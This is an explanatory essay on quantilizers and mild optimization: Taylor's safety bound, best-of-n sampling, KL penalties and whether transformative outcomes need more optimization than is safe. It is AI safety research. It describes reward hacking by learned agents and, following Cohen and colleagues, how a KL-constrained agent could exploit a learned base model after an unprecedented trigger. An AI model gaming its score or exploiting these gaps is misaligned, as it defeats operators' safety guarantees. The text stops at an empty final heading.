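# Whether transformative outcomes require more optimization than a human-like base distribution safely allows

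## Selection, probability and the quantilizer

A quantilizer is a design for an AI agent that limits how hard the agent optimizes. An ordinary optimizing agent scores every available action and takes the one with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a range of actions that its operators already trust, such as those a competent person might take in its place, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

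Taylor's proposal is part of a wider search for "mild optimization". The standard illustration, from the wiki entry *Mild optimization*, is an AI whose only goal is that at least one car be pink. A mild optimizer would paint one car and stop, but a maximizer would continue, because it prefers a 0.9999 probability of at least one pink car to a 0.999 probability, and there may always be some way to use more energy to raise the probability slightly. The dispute is over how much mildness limits an agent, and whether it could still do the things for which people most want advanced AI.

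### Choosing by an imperfect score

We can think of an agent as something that selects. It starts with a set of possible actions, some much more likely than others, and moves probability toward the ones that score well. The starting distribution is called the *base distribution*. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a set of human actions, each weighted by how likely a person is to perform it.

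The score is called the *proxy utility* because it only approximates what the operators want. *Hidden cost* is the harm that the score leaves out, the difference between an action's score and its actual worth. In MIRI's example, an agent's task is to make money on the stock market, and its score does not include whether the market crashes as a result.

Milder versions of this have already happened. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximized its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were being evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over, which counted as high velocity.

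A score can work well on ordinary cases and still lead to bad choices. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a text generator with three possible outputs. Two are common, each appearing 49% of the time. One has a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, and the other has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of only 0.4, but it triggers a flaw in the score and receives 0.64. Higher scores go with higher quality across the generator's usual output, yet always choosing the top score selects the worst of the three. This tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal under strong selection is known as Goodhart's law.

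People check a score against the cases they have seen, so they can easily miss errors on rare actions. An error on an action that comes up one time in a thousand barely changes the score's average accuracy, but a search for the maximum will tend to select that action if the error makes its score too high.

### Twelve plans for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to shorten its waiting times and scores each plan by how many minutes it cuts from the average recorded wait. The base distribution describes the plans the hospital's managers would choose if nobody interfered. The numbers are illustrative, and harm the score misses is also measured in minutes.

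| | Plan | Base probability | Score | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put up signs about arriving on time | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Send reminders by text message | 18% | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Space out the appointments | 15% | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | Add a nurse at the front desk | 13% | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | Open an hour earlier | 10% | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | Handle routine cases by phone | 8% | 15 | 0 |
| 7 | Hire a temporary doctor | 6% | 18 | 0 |
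| 8 | Open a fast lane for minor injuries | 5% | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | Reorganize the whole department | 3% | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | Let nurses treat and discharge simple cases | 1.5% | 38 | 0 |
| 11 | Turn away patients who look complicated | 0.4% | 45 | 100 |
| 12 | Log patients as arrived only once a doctor is free | 0.1% | 60 | 200 |

A maximizer takes plan 12. The recorded wait nearly vanishes, and so does any record of who is getting sicker in the corridor.

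A quantilizer has one setting, *q*, the fraction of the base distribution it keeps. It ranks actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until their base probabilities add up to *q*, and then draws one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer picks a with probability D(a)/q if a is above the cutoff and zero if it is below. An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability.

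| q | What the agent may pick | Average score | Average hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All twelve plans | 10.3 | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | Plans 8 to 12 | 30.2 | 6 | 24.2 |
| 0.01 | Plans 10 to 12 | 43 | 60 | −17 |
| 0.001 or less | Plan 12 | 60 | 200 | −140 |

At q = 1 the agent imitates the managers. At q = 0.1 it scores about three times as high, and most of the gain is real. At lower values of q, the score keeps rising but the actual result collapses, and with q near 0 the quantilizer has become a maximizer over the twelve plans. Nobody at the hospital could use such a table to choose the best q, because they wouldn't have the hidden-cost column, and any costs they knew about would already be in the score.

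The *density ratio* of an action is its probability under the selecting agent divided by its probability under the base distribution. For a quantilizer, this ratio never exceeds 1/q. Plan 12's probability rises from 0.1% to 1% at q = 0.1, and to 10% at q = 0.01. This cap provides the safety guarantee. According to MIRI, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The hospital example reaches both limits because all of its harmful plans are at the top of the ranking. An action with zero base probability keeps zero probability at every q, so a quantilizer cannot choose anything that its trusted source would never do.

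Taylor meant the design to fix a problem with satisficing, an older idea in which an agent accepts any plan that is good enough. Extreme plans can also be good enough. If the threshold is a 0.95 chance of success, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance passes, and so does a plan to build a maximizer and hand it the job. A quantilizer is less exposed to this problem if the trusted source would hardly ever build a maximizer, because the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the source to build one.

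### Counting improbability in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed measuring optimization in bits, a logarithmic unit that makes the very small fractions in this subject easier to handle. An agent's optimization power is log₂(1/p), where p is the total probability, under some prior measure, of all outcomes the agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. Yudkowsky also allowed for the same calculation over plans. For a quantilizer it gives log₂(1/q), so each extra bit halves the set of options the agent keeps.

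| Fraction kept (q) | Bits of optimization |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 |
| 1 in a million | about 20 |
| 1 in a trillion | about 40 |

Bits of optimization can only be counted relative to a base distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explicitly includes one, a default distribution over what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Yudkowsky noticed early on that a solution obvious to a person therefore counts as very little optimization by that person's own measure, even if a chimpanzee would have great trouble finding it.

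The model of optimization as drawing options and keeping the good ones may not apply to every case. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argued that "optimization" covers two different things. A selection process can try any option, see how good it is and try again, and only the final output matters. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets one flight, with partial feedback and no chance to go back. Its "space of possibilities" therefore consists of flights that never took place, and the choice of an unoptimized baseline becomes largely a matter of judgement. Demski considered both notions meaningful and noted that they often mix. For example, a chess program controls a single game by searching through many possible moves.

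David Manheim developed the distinction further. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, improves a candidate in small steps. It searches one region closely without ranking the rest of the space, which makes it far more efficient than drawing points at random and makes its bits of optimization hard to count.

Both objections seem right, and they limit what bits can measure. Bits measure how unusual a result is under a stated distribution, but not how much work it took to reach. The measure fits a quantilizer exactly, because a quantilizer by definition selects from an explicit distribution, but it describes a scientist who works through a problem one step at a time much more loosely.

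### Best-of-n sampling

A practical quantilizer would have to draw samples, because nobody can list every action a person might take along with its probability. A generative model trained on human writing is the natural source for these samples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) describes the simplest method, which is to give the model the task, draw about 1/q outputs, and return the one with the highest score. This is *best-of-n sampling*, with n equal to 1/q.

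Best-of-10 closely matches a 0.1-quantilizer at the top of the ranking but not lower down. In the hospital example, best-of-10 returns plan 12 about 1% of the time and plan 11 about 3.9% of the time, compared with 1% and 4% for the quantilizer. But there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten draws miss the top tenth of the distribution, in which case best-of-10 returns an ordinary plan, which the quantilizer never does.

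*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output. If no two outputs have the same score, the probability of output y is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than y and G is the share that scores strictly lower. F − G is the base probability of y. For two numbers between 0 and 1, the difference of their nth powers is at most n times their difference. So best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, which is the same cap that a quantilizer has with q = 1/n.

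Research on language models reports the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence more often than the largest density ratio. The KL divergence is the mean logarithm of the density ratio over the actions the selecting agent takes, so it measures average departure from the base distribution. The largest density ratio is a worst-case measure, because a single action can make it enormous.

A policy can have a small KL divergence from its base distribution and still have a very large worst-case density ratio. Suppose an agent copies its base distribution 99% of the time and otherwise takes one particular action to which that distribution gives a probability of one in a billion. Its KL divergence is only about 0.2 bits, but the density ratio of that action is about ten million. If the action is catastrophic, the agent has about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe despite the small KL divergence. Best-of-n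 limits both quantities. Beirami and colleagues proved that its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier work had taken to be exact. For n = 1,000, this bound is about 8.5 bits, a little under the 10 bits of the matching quantilizer. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, bounds the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence and approaches the logarithm of the worst-case ratio as the order increases. In that limit the bound tends to log n, which agrees with the cap of n on the density ratio.

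Each additional bit of optimization from sampling doubles the number of draws needed, so ten bits take about a thousand draws and twenty take about a million. Jermyn thought the gain too small for the compute required, and expected that training a bigger model for longer would usually be a better use of it.

Extra draws can also do harm when the score is imperfect. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe selection by a learned score as standard practice where nobody can check answers directly. They prove that best-of-n is optimal when n is properly tuned, as judged by one common measure, how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to a reference answer. When n is too large, the method starts to pick poor answers that score well. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under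 which this decline in answer quality is inevitable.

All of this favours a moderate q, which may not provide enough optimization for transformative outcomes. *Mild optimization* raises the worry that a quantilizer would tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable as things stand. The results that people most hope for from advanced AI, such as a major scientific discovery or a single action that would end the danger from AI, may be so improbable under any trusted distribution that only a very small q would reach them. It is unclear whether any q is small enough to reach such results and still large enough for the guarantee to be worth having.

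## How far a quantilizer can safely depart from its base distribution

Operators who give a quantilizer a hard task have to decide how small q can be. That depends on how often the base distribution accomplishes the task, how often it causes a catastrophe, and how much risk the operators will accept. Taylor proved an inequality that relates these three quantities.

### Taylor's bound

As before, D(a) is the base probability of action a. Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes that action, and h(a) is the action's hidden cost, which we assume for now is never negative. The proof has three steps.

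1. For every action, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, which is the cap on the density ratio. Only an action that straddles the cutoff needs checking. Its leftover share is at most D(a)/q, because that action and the ones above it have a combined base probability of at least q.
2. Multiply both sides by h(a). The inequality survives because h(a) is never negative, so Q(a)h(a) ≤ D(a)h(a)/q.
3. Add this up over all actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side becomes the base distribution's expected hidden cost divided by q.

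The proof doesn't depend on what the hidden cost is, so the bound holds for every non-negative cost, including costs nobody has thought of. To calculate the bound for a given q, the operators need to know only the average cost under the base distribution. For the hospital's quantilizer, the true cost equals the bound at q = 0.1 and q = 0.01. At q = 0.001 the bound is 600 minutes but the true cost is only 200, because plan 12's probability has already reached 1.

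The cap on the density ratio is also necessary. If an agent takes some action with more than 1/q times its probability under the base distribution, a hidden cost on that action alone will violate the bound.

### Why no other agent has a better guarantee

Carey restated Taylor's results as a "robust reward problem". The agent has a set of actions, an explicit reward (the score), and a distribution of human demonstrations. An implicit reward covers everything the score leaves out, and the agent knows only that this reward belongs to some set of possibilities. True performance is the sum of the two rewards. Carey rates each strategy by its worst true performance across all implicit rewards consistent with the demonstrations.

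If the implicit reward could be anything, no strategy could guarantee a good result. Carey therefore assumes that the demonstrations are "k-adequate", meaning that the demonstrators' average implicit reward is at least −k. A teacher who forgets to write a requirement into the score should still mostly satisfy it in their own behaviour.

When the implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. Carey's version of Taylor's optimality theorem is that no strategy with the same largest density ratio can guarantee more. Consider any strategy whose largest density ratio is 1/q, and an adversary who makes the implicit reward negative only on the action with that ratio. The demonstrators take this action with probability D(a), so the adversary can set its implicit reward to −k/D(a) and still respect k-adequacy. The strategy takes the action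 with probability D(a)/q, so it loses k/q on average. Every strategy with this largest density ratio has the same worst-case loss, so the one with the highest average score has the best guarantee. A quantilizer achieves that score by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the ratio allows, then the next highest, until no probability is left.

The hospital can now choose q. It cannot see the hidden harm of each plan, but it needs only the average for its managers' own plans, k = 0.6. The guarantee is the average score minus 0.6/q.

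| q | Average score | 0.6/q | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| 0.2 | 23.5 | 3 | 20.5 |
| 0.1 | 30.2 | 6 | 24.2 |
| 0.05 | 35.4 | 12 | 23.4 |
| 0.01 | 43 | 60 | −17 |

The best choice is q = 0.1. If all the plans had scored about the same, the hospital would have done best to imitate its managers, because selecting among them would have added risk for almost no gain. If k had been 0, it could have taken the top-scoring plan that any manager might choose.

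### Why a penalty on unusual actions is weaker

A simpler design would penalize unusual actions. The agent could maximize U(a) + λ log₂ D(a), where U(a) is the action's score, D(a) is its base probability, and λ is the number of points subtracted each time that probability halves. But such an agent still picks one action and takes it with certainty.

Suppose the hospital sets λ to 5 minutes. Plan 12, which logs patients as arrived only once a doctor is free, has a base probability of one in a thousand, or about 10 halvings. The penalty cuts its score from 60 points to about 10, while the runner-up, plan 10, is left with fewer than 8. The agent therefore always chooses plan 12, at a density ratio of 1,000. If λ is 10, it chooses plan 8, the fast lane for minor injuries, which happens to be harmless. The density ratio is still 20, so if the hospital had missed some harm in that plan, the expected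 harm from it would be 20 times what it is under the base distribution.

The problem is worse when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. Each exact action then has a base probability of zero, and Carey shows that an agent that settles on a single action can do arbitrarily badly.

Developers of language models more often penalize the whole policy's KL divergence from the base model. The best policy under this penalty doesn't collapse onto one action, because it takes each action with probability proportional to D(a) times an exponential of the action's score. But the exponential is unbounded, so the density ratio is too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that relaxing the penalty yields more and more real utility if the score's errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. If such errors are less rare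 (heavy-tailed), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with light-tailed error, so the failure may not affect current training much. But they note that heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications, and that future sources of reward could have them. A quantilizer's bound holds for both light-tailed and heavy-tailed error, as long as the average hidden harm under the base distribution is finite.

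### The budget

Taylor's bound can be turned into a budget. Let c be the probability that an action drawn from the base distribution causes a catastrophe, and let e be the highest probability of catastrophe that the operators will tolerate. Count a catastrophe as a hidden cost of 1 and anything else as 0. The quantilizer then causes a catastrophe with probability at most c/q, and to keep this within e the operators need

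q ≥ c/e.

The quantilizer can apply at most log₂(e/c) bits of optimization. If c is greater than e, even an agent that only imitates the base distribution exceeds the tolerance.

The same cap limits success. Let p be the success probability, the total base probability of all actions that achieve the task. The quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q, or 1 if that is smaller. For near-certain success, q can be no larger than about p, and for the guarantee it can be no smaller than c/e. Both are possible only if

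p ≥ c/e.

Suppose a task has a success probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, and the operators tolerate a risk of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

If c is 2⁻⁶⁰, the operators can let q go as low as 2⁻⁵⁰, but they only need to lower it to 2⁻⁴⁰. At that setting the quantilizer can succeed with certainty, and the chance of catastrophe is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, which is about a thousandth of the limit they set.

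If c is 2⁻³⁰, q cannot go below 2⁻²⁰. The chance of success is then at most 2⁻⁴⁰ divided by 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. At q = 2⁻⁴⁰ the quantilizer could succeed, but the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The table adds two more cases with the same tolerance.

| Success probability p | Catastrophe probability c | Smallest q within the budget | Highest chance of success |
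|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | certain |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁵ | 2⁻³⁵ | about 3% |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | about one in a million |
| 2⁻³ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 12.5% |

To fit the budget, a task's ratio of success probability to catastrophe probability under the base distribution, p/c, must be at least 1/e. Here, that means success must be at least about a thousand times as likely as catastrophe. The one-in-a-trillion task in the top row meets this condition, but the task in the last row doesn't, even though one person in eight would accomplish it.

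Trying again doesn't improve the ratio. In the third row, the operators would need about a million attempts to have a good chance of success, even if every failure were harmless and easy to recognize. Each attempt carries a risk of up to one in a thousand, so the bound on the total risk reaches 1 after about a thousand attempts.

### How pessimistic the bound is

The limit on catastrophic risk is a worst case, reached only if every catastrophic action in the base distribution scores well enough for the quantilizer to keep it. Many human catastrophes come from carelessness or bad luck and would score badly on almost any task, so a quantilizer would discard them.

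In the case with c = 2⁻³⁰, suppose the operators ignore the budget and set q to 2⁻⁴⁰. If a plan's score were unrelated to whether it was catastrophic, the selected plans would be catastrophic 2⁻³⁰ of the time, as in the base distribution, and the operators would be far inside their tolerance. But catastrophic plans are also a thousand times as common as successful ones, so every successful plan could be catastrophic, and the true risk could be anything from 0 to 1. Taylor's bound therefore gives no assurance for a task that exceeds the budget, and the operators would need some other reason to believe that the best-scoring plans are safe. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that they are, and excellent plans may be linked to dangerous ones in other ways too.

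The limit on success errs in the opposite direction, because it assumes that the score ranks every successful action above every unsuccessful one. Suppose that a flaw in the score lets some useless plans outrank all the successes, and that these plans have a total base probability of 2⁻³⁸, four times that of the successes. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁴⁰ would then never succeed. Widening q to 5 × 2⁻⁴⁰ would include all the useless plans and all the successes, giving a 20% chance of success, the highest possible. This can happen even if none of the useless plans is dangerous, so a task can meet the budget condition and still fail because of a poor score.

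### When the hidden term can also be a benefit

Taylor's proof required hidden costs that are never negative. Carey describes this condition as allowing actions to be much worse than they look but not much better. Small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee only slightly, and Carey extends it to implicit rewards with any fixed upper limit, though it fails without one.

Suppose the hospital's text-message reminders, which have a base probability of 18%, also lead many patients to take their medicine, a hidden benefit worth 100 minutes. Suppose also that letting nurses discharge simple cases, which has a base probability of 1.5%, has a hidden cost of 1,200 minutes because they miss a rare illness. If we ignore the other hidden costs, the two plans contribute +18 and −18 minutes under the base distribution, so the managers' average hidden effect is zero. A 0.1-quantilizer drops the text messages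 and takes the nurse plan 15% of the time, for an average hidden loss of 180 minutes.

Carey proves that this can happen to any strategy that departs from the demonstrations at all. Such a strategy must take some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. An adversary can assign a huge harm to the first action and a balancing benefit to the second.

| What the implicit reward can be | Strategy with the best guarantee |
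|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited benefit | Quantilizing |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefit | Maximizing or imitating, depending on the numbers |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Imitating |

Everyday human behaviour may belong in the bottom row. Small acts can have large unforeseen consequences, good and bad, which may roughly cancel out across a population. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The guarantee is more plausible for a narrow task with few routes to large unseen benefits, such as designing a machine part, than for an agent acting freely in the world.

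Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In each, an agent that maximized the score exploited the way it was scored. One agent was supposed to drive a car to a finish line but got its score for moving right, so it stayed on the hill to the right. Another made a hopping robot lean forward, which scored well, but the robot fell over. The third played video pinball and trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

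The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations and beat the maximizers on true performance in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score, but the quantilizer's clearest success was at hopping. These results are modest evidence that the method can work outside its proven conditions. However, they involve fewer than seven bits of optimization, and the pinball data comprised only 380 games, so the top 1% was about four games.

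### When the base distribution is unsafe

Taylor's bound compares the quantilizer with its base distribution, so it guarantees little safety if that distribution is dangerous. Human behaviour includes crime and recklessness, which both count toward c.

Another problem is that the operators would have to learn the base distribution from data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an agent stays close to a learned model of trusted people instead of to the people themselves. Training pushes the model to give a reasonable probability to whatever the people do, but it does much less to stop the model from giving some probability to things they would never do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor also has to assign some probability to many different actions. The agent can then amplify the probability of actions the people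 would never take.

The argument is easiest to follow with an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more prior weight. One such hypothesis is that people behave normally until some simple event that has never happened in the data, such as the demonstrator sending an email to the White House, and afterwards do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. This fits all past data as well as the hypothesis that people always behave normally, so it gets less weight only because it is more complicated. If it takes Δ extra bits to describe, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the normal hypothesis.

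Cohen and colleagues derive from this that an agent under a KL constraint can switch to a nearly reward-maximizing policy after such an event while using only about Δ bits of divergence. The result also matters for quantilizers. If maximizing the reward is catastrophic and Δ is 30, then after such an event the learned model's c is at least around 2⁻³⁰, as in the failing case above, even if the real people's c is zero.

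More data would hardly help. The predictor is vulnerable as long as some simple event remains unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Real language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, so the researchers also trained an agent by reinforcement learning while keeping it close to the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The base model seldom gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and the agent exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

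They suggest an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the exact method takes too much computation, and they had no approximation to test.

### When nobody knows c

Calculating the budget requires an estimate of c, but small probabilities are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that c is below x, the operators need to sample about 3/x actions without a catastrophe.

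Sampling can show that c is low enough when selection is modest. With q = 0.01 and a tolerated risk of one in a thousand, c must be at most one in 100,000, which about 300,000 harmless samples would support. With q = 2⁻⁴⁰ and about the same tolerance, c must be at most 2⁻⁵⁰, which would take more than three quadrillion harmless samples. If all eight billion people contributed one plan a day, collecting that many would take over a thousand years. Someone would also have to judge correctly whether each plan would have led to catastrophe. A value of c this small would therefore have to rest on an argument about why catastrophes are so rare, and if that argument underestimates c by a factor of a thousand, the permitted risk will be a thousand times too high.

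### Setting q from the score's error

Operators who cannot estimate c can instead measure how inaccurate the score is. Suppose they know that the score differs from the true value by at most k on average over the base distribution. They can then treat the amount by which the score overestimates an action as a hidden cost, so the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. The operators pick the q that maximizes this lower bound. To get k, they can set aside some plans whose outcomes people have already evaluated, compare those evaluations with the scores, and add a margin for sampling error.

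A more refined version of the rule replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible true values, so the agent has a measure of its own uncertainty.

The operators first establish that, on ordinary plans, this distribution usually gives a good probability to the true value. They measure the shortfall as the average negative logarithm of that probability, adding a constant if needed to keep it nonnegative. By the same three steps as Taylor's proof, selection can raise the average shortfall by at most a factor of 1/q. The agent then considers every value function compatible with this looser limit and chooses the distribution over plans that does best in the worst case among them.

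This rule automatically selects more strongly when the true value is better known, and keeps the agent close to ordinary behaviour when little is known about it. The best distribution is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are least reliable. In the hospital example, this might remove plans 11 and 12, which a standard quantilizer always keeps.

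The rule tightly limits how small q can be. If true values and scores both lie between 0 and 1, the quantilizer's average score is at most 1, so the guarantee is positive only if the average error k is smaller than q. An average error of 1% rules out any q of 1% or less. To justify q = 2⁻⁴⁰, the operators would need a score with an average error below one part in a trillion, which they usually could not establish without evaluating about a trillion plans. The rule therefore suits tasks that need moderate selection and where people can check many examples.

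### The cost of drawing samples

Even when a small q is safe, it may take a lot of compute. Best-of-n sampling takes about 1/q draws per decision, and about 4.6/q draws for a 99% chance of including at least one action from the top fraction q.

A system that can write and score a thousand plans a second would draw 2²⁰ plans in about 17 minutes and 2⁴⁰ in about 35 years. Ten thousand such systems could draw 2⁴⁰ plans in a little over a day, but would need more than three thousand years to draw 2⁶⁰. These figures assume that scoring a plan takes almost no time. If it requires a laboratory experiment, even a million samples may be too many.

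A directed search could find a high-scoring plan with far fewer evaluations. But an agent that takes the plan it finds chooses one action with certainty, and its density ratio may be very large. To keep Taylor's bound, a faster method has to choose each plan with about the same probability as the quantilizer would.

This is possible in some settings. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for computing a quantilizer's policy in a finite Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects rewards. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The method needs an explicit model of every state, which nobody has for something like a scientific research project. It also assumes that hidden costs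 add up across steps, which can fail when an agent quantilizes several steps in a row.

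## The argument that the most valuable outcomes lie too far out

Some tasks are beyond any quantilizer that keeps to its budget. Several writers on AI risk give reasons to think that the most important tasks are among them. Put together, their reasons make the following argument:

1. What matters most is a transformative outcome, one that changes the world's situation greatly, such as a cure for cancer or a deed that ends the danger from AI.
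2. Under any base distribution that people could trust, the success probability of such an outcome is vanishingly small.
3. A quantilizer therefore needs many bits of optimization to reach it.
4. That many bits void the safety guarantee.
5. So a safe quantilizer is not useful enough.

This argument is a reconstruction whose premises come from different texts, most of which concern advanced AI in general. Yudkowsky supplies the most demanding form of premise 1 and part of the case for premise 2. Barnett and Gillen (2024) add to that case in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* by describing what makes large scientific projects hard. Premise 3 is arithmetic, because near-certain success requires q to be no larger than about p. *Mild optimization*, first published on the reference site Arbital, provides the link to quantilizers by raising a worry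 about good long-run outcomes that are "very improbable given status quo". None of these writers defends premise 4 in terms of a trusted base distribution.

People online sometimes reduce the argument to the claim that curing cancer is an unlikely thing to do, so nobody can ask an AI to do it while allowing it only likely actions.

Taylor may not have disagreed, since the title in MIRI's announcement describes quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizers "for limited optimization". The argument therefore matters most to people who hope quantilizers could also take on the largest tasks.

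### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's 2022 case for premise 1 starts from competition. Chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, so he expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. A careful developer who builds only weak, harmless systems doesn't stop the others from building dangerous ones, a problem Yudkowsky calls the "safe-but-useless" trade-off. He compares this to building a sponge, which is also very safe but doesn't stop a careless company from ending the world six months later.

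The first developers would therefore have to use their AI for a *pivotal act*, one large action that prevents anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he imagined self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air and melt the GPUs. He doesn't advocate this, but chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He has a different act in mind that would be easier to do safely but is also politically unthinkable.

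He also claims that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning acts that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. If people could already carry out such an act themselves, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. If they can't, they need a system that does things they could not work out for themselves, and such a system is no longer too weak to be dangerous.

One of Ngo's candidates was to monitor every advanced AI project, but Yudkowsky answered that governments would never agree to monitoring strict enough to work. Another was to have an AI produce arguments that would persuade world leaders to restrict AI. Yudkowsky thought this would take superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst ability to try to make safe. Ngo also suggested using AI to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Yudkowsky considered this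 more dangerous than nanotechnology, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Barnett and Gillen hold a similar view more tentatively. They know of no way to stop careless developers without a powerful, aligned AI, and they would welcome being wrong.

Yudkowsky's reasoning about pivotal acts also bears on premise 2. He argues that if ordinary people had a reasonable chance of performing one, somebody should have done it by now. Whether the world needs a single decisive act is a separate dispute, and Ngo suspected that the framing "builds in doom by default".

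A record of failure only loosely limits the probability of success, however. If a thousand groups had tried independently and failed, we could be 95% confident that the success probability was below about 0.3%. That would show that success takes at least eight bits of optimization, but not forty. And few groups have tried anything of the kind. Part of the reason nobody has destroyed the world's chips is that almost nobody wants to, so the lack of success is weak evidence of how good a plan people would produce if asked.

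### Hard tasks

Barnett and Gillen, who wrote their report at MIRI, start from science. They define a *hard task* as one with many possible action sequences, of which only a very small fraction succeed. It also requires a wide range of skills, involves unforeseen obstacles, and can be specified only by its outcome. Someone who bakes a cake from exact instructions already has the list of actions. But while people can describe a successful cancer treatment as one that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, they can't list the steps that lead to it.

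Their examples include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The AI they have in mind would speed up research on this scale about thirtyfold, which means doing about 97% of the work. They accept that an AI could be safe and economically useful at easier tasks, such as writing fairly simple code, but they don't think such an AI could speed up research dramatically.

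Much of their argument depends on unforeseen obstacles. A designer of a fusion rocket may test the steel, find it inadequate, and have to renegotiate with the supplier or find another. Nobody can list all such problems in advance and store an answer to each, so a capable AI has to work out answers as the problems appear. It also has to learn facts and skills that nobody had when its training ended. The worry for a quantilizer is that its trusted source has never faced the situations in which the quantilizer will have to act.

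But the probability of success can be substantial even when only a tiny fraction of possible sequences succeed. Suppose a project meets a hundred obstacles in turn, and each allows ten responses, of which one works. Only one sequence in 10¹⁰⁰ succeeds, yet a team that picks the right response 99% of the time would finish the project 37% of the time. A team that was right only 75% of the time would finish about once in three trillion attempts, a probability low enough to support premise 2. But if that second team had three independent tries at each obstacle, and lost only time when it was wrong, its chance of finishing would rise to about 21%.

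So the definition of a hard task leaves premise 2 open. Whether the premise is true depends on trusted people's ability to deal with each obstacle and recover from their mistakes. Barnett and Gillen don't use "hard" to mean that people could never achieve a task even with substantial effort, and people completed all the projects just mentioned.

Yudkowsky thinks that a pivotal act is different because its mistakes can't be undone. A developer could not make a thousand failed attempts to burn all GPUs, since other people would notice. A developer also could not train an AI through a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, so the AI's abilities would have to carry over from safer and cheaper tasks. The same problem would apply to a quantilizer's scores. The operators could draw a trillion plans for a pivotal act without carrying out any of them, but they would have no past results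 to check the scores against.

### The outcome pump

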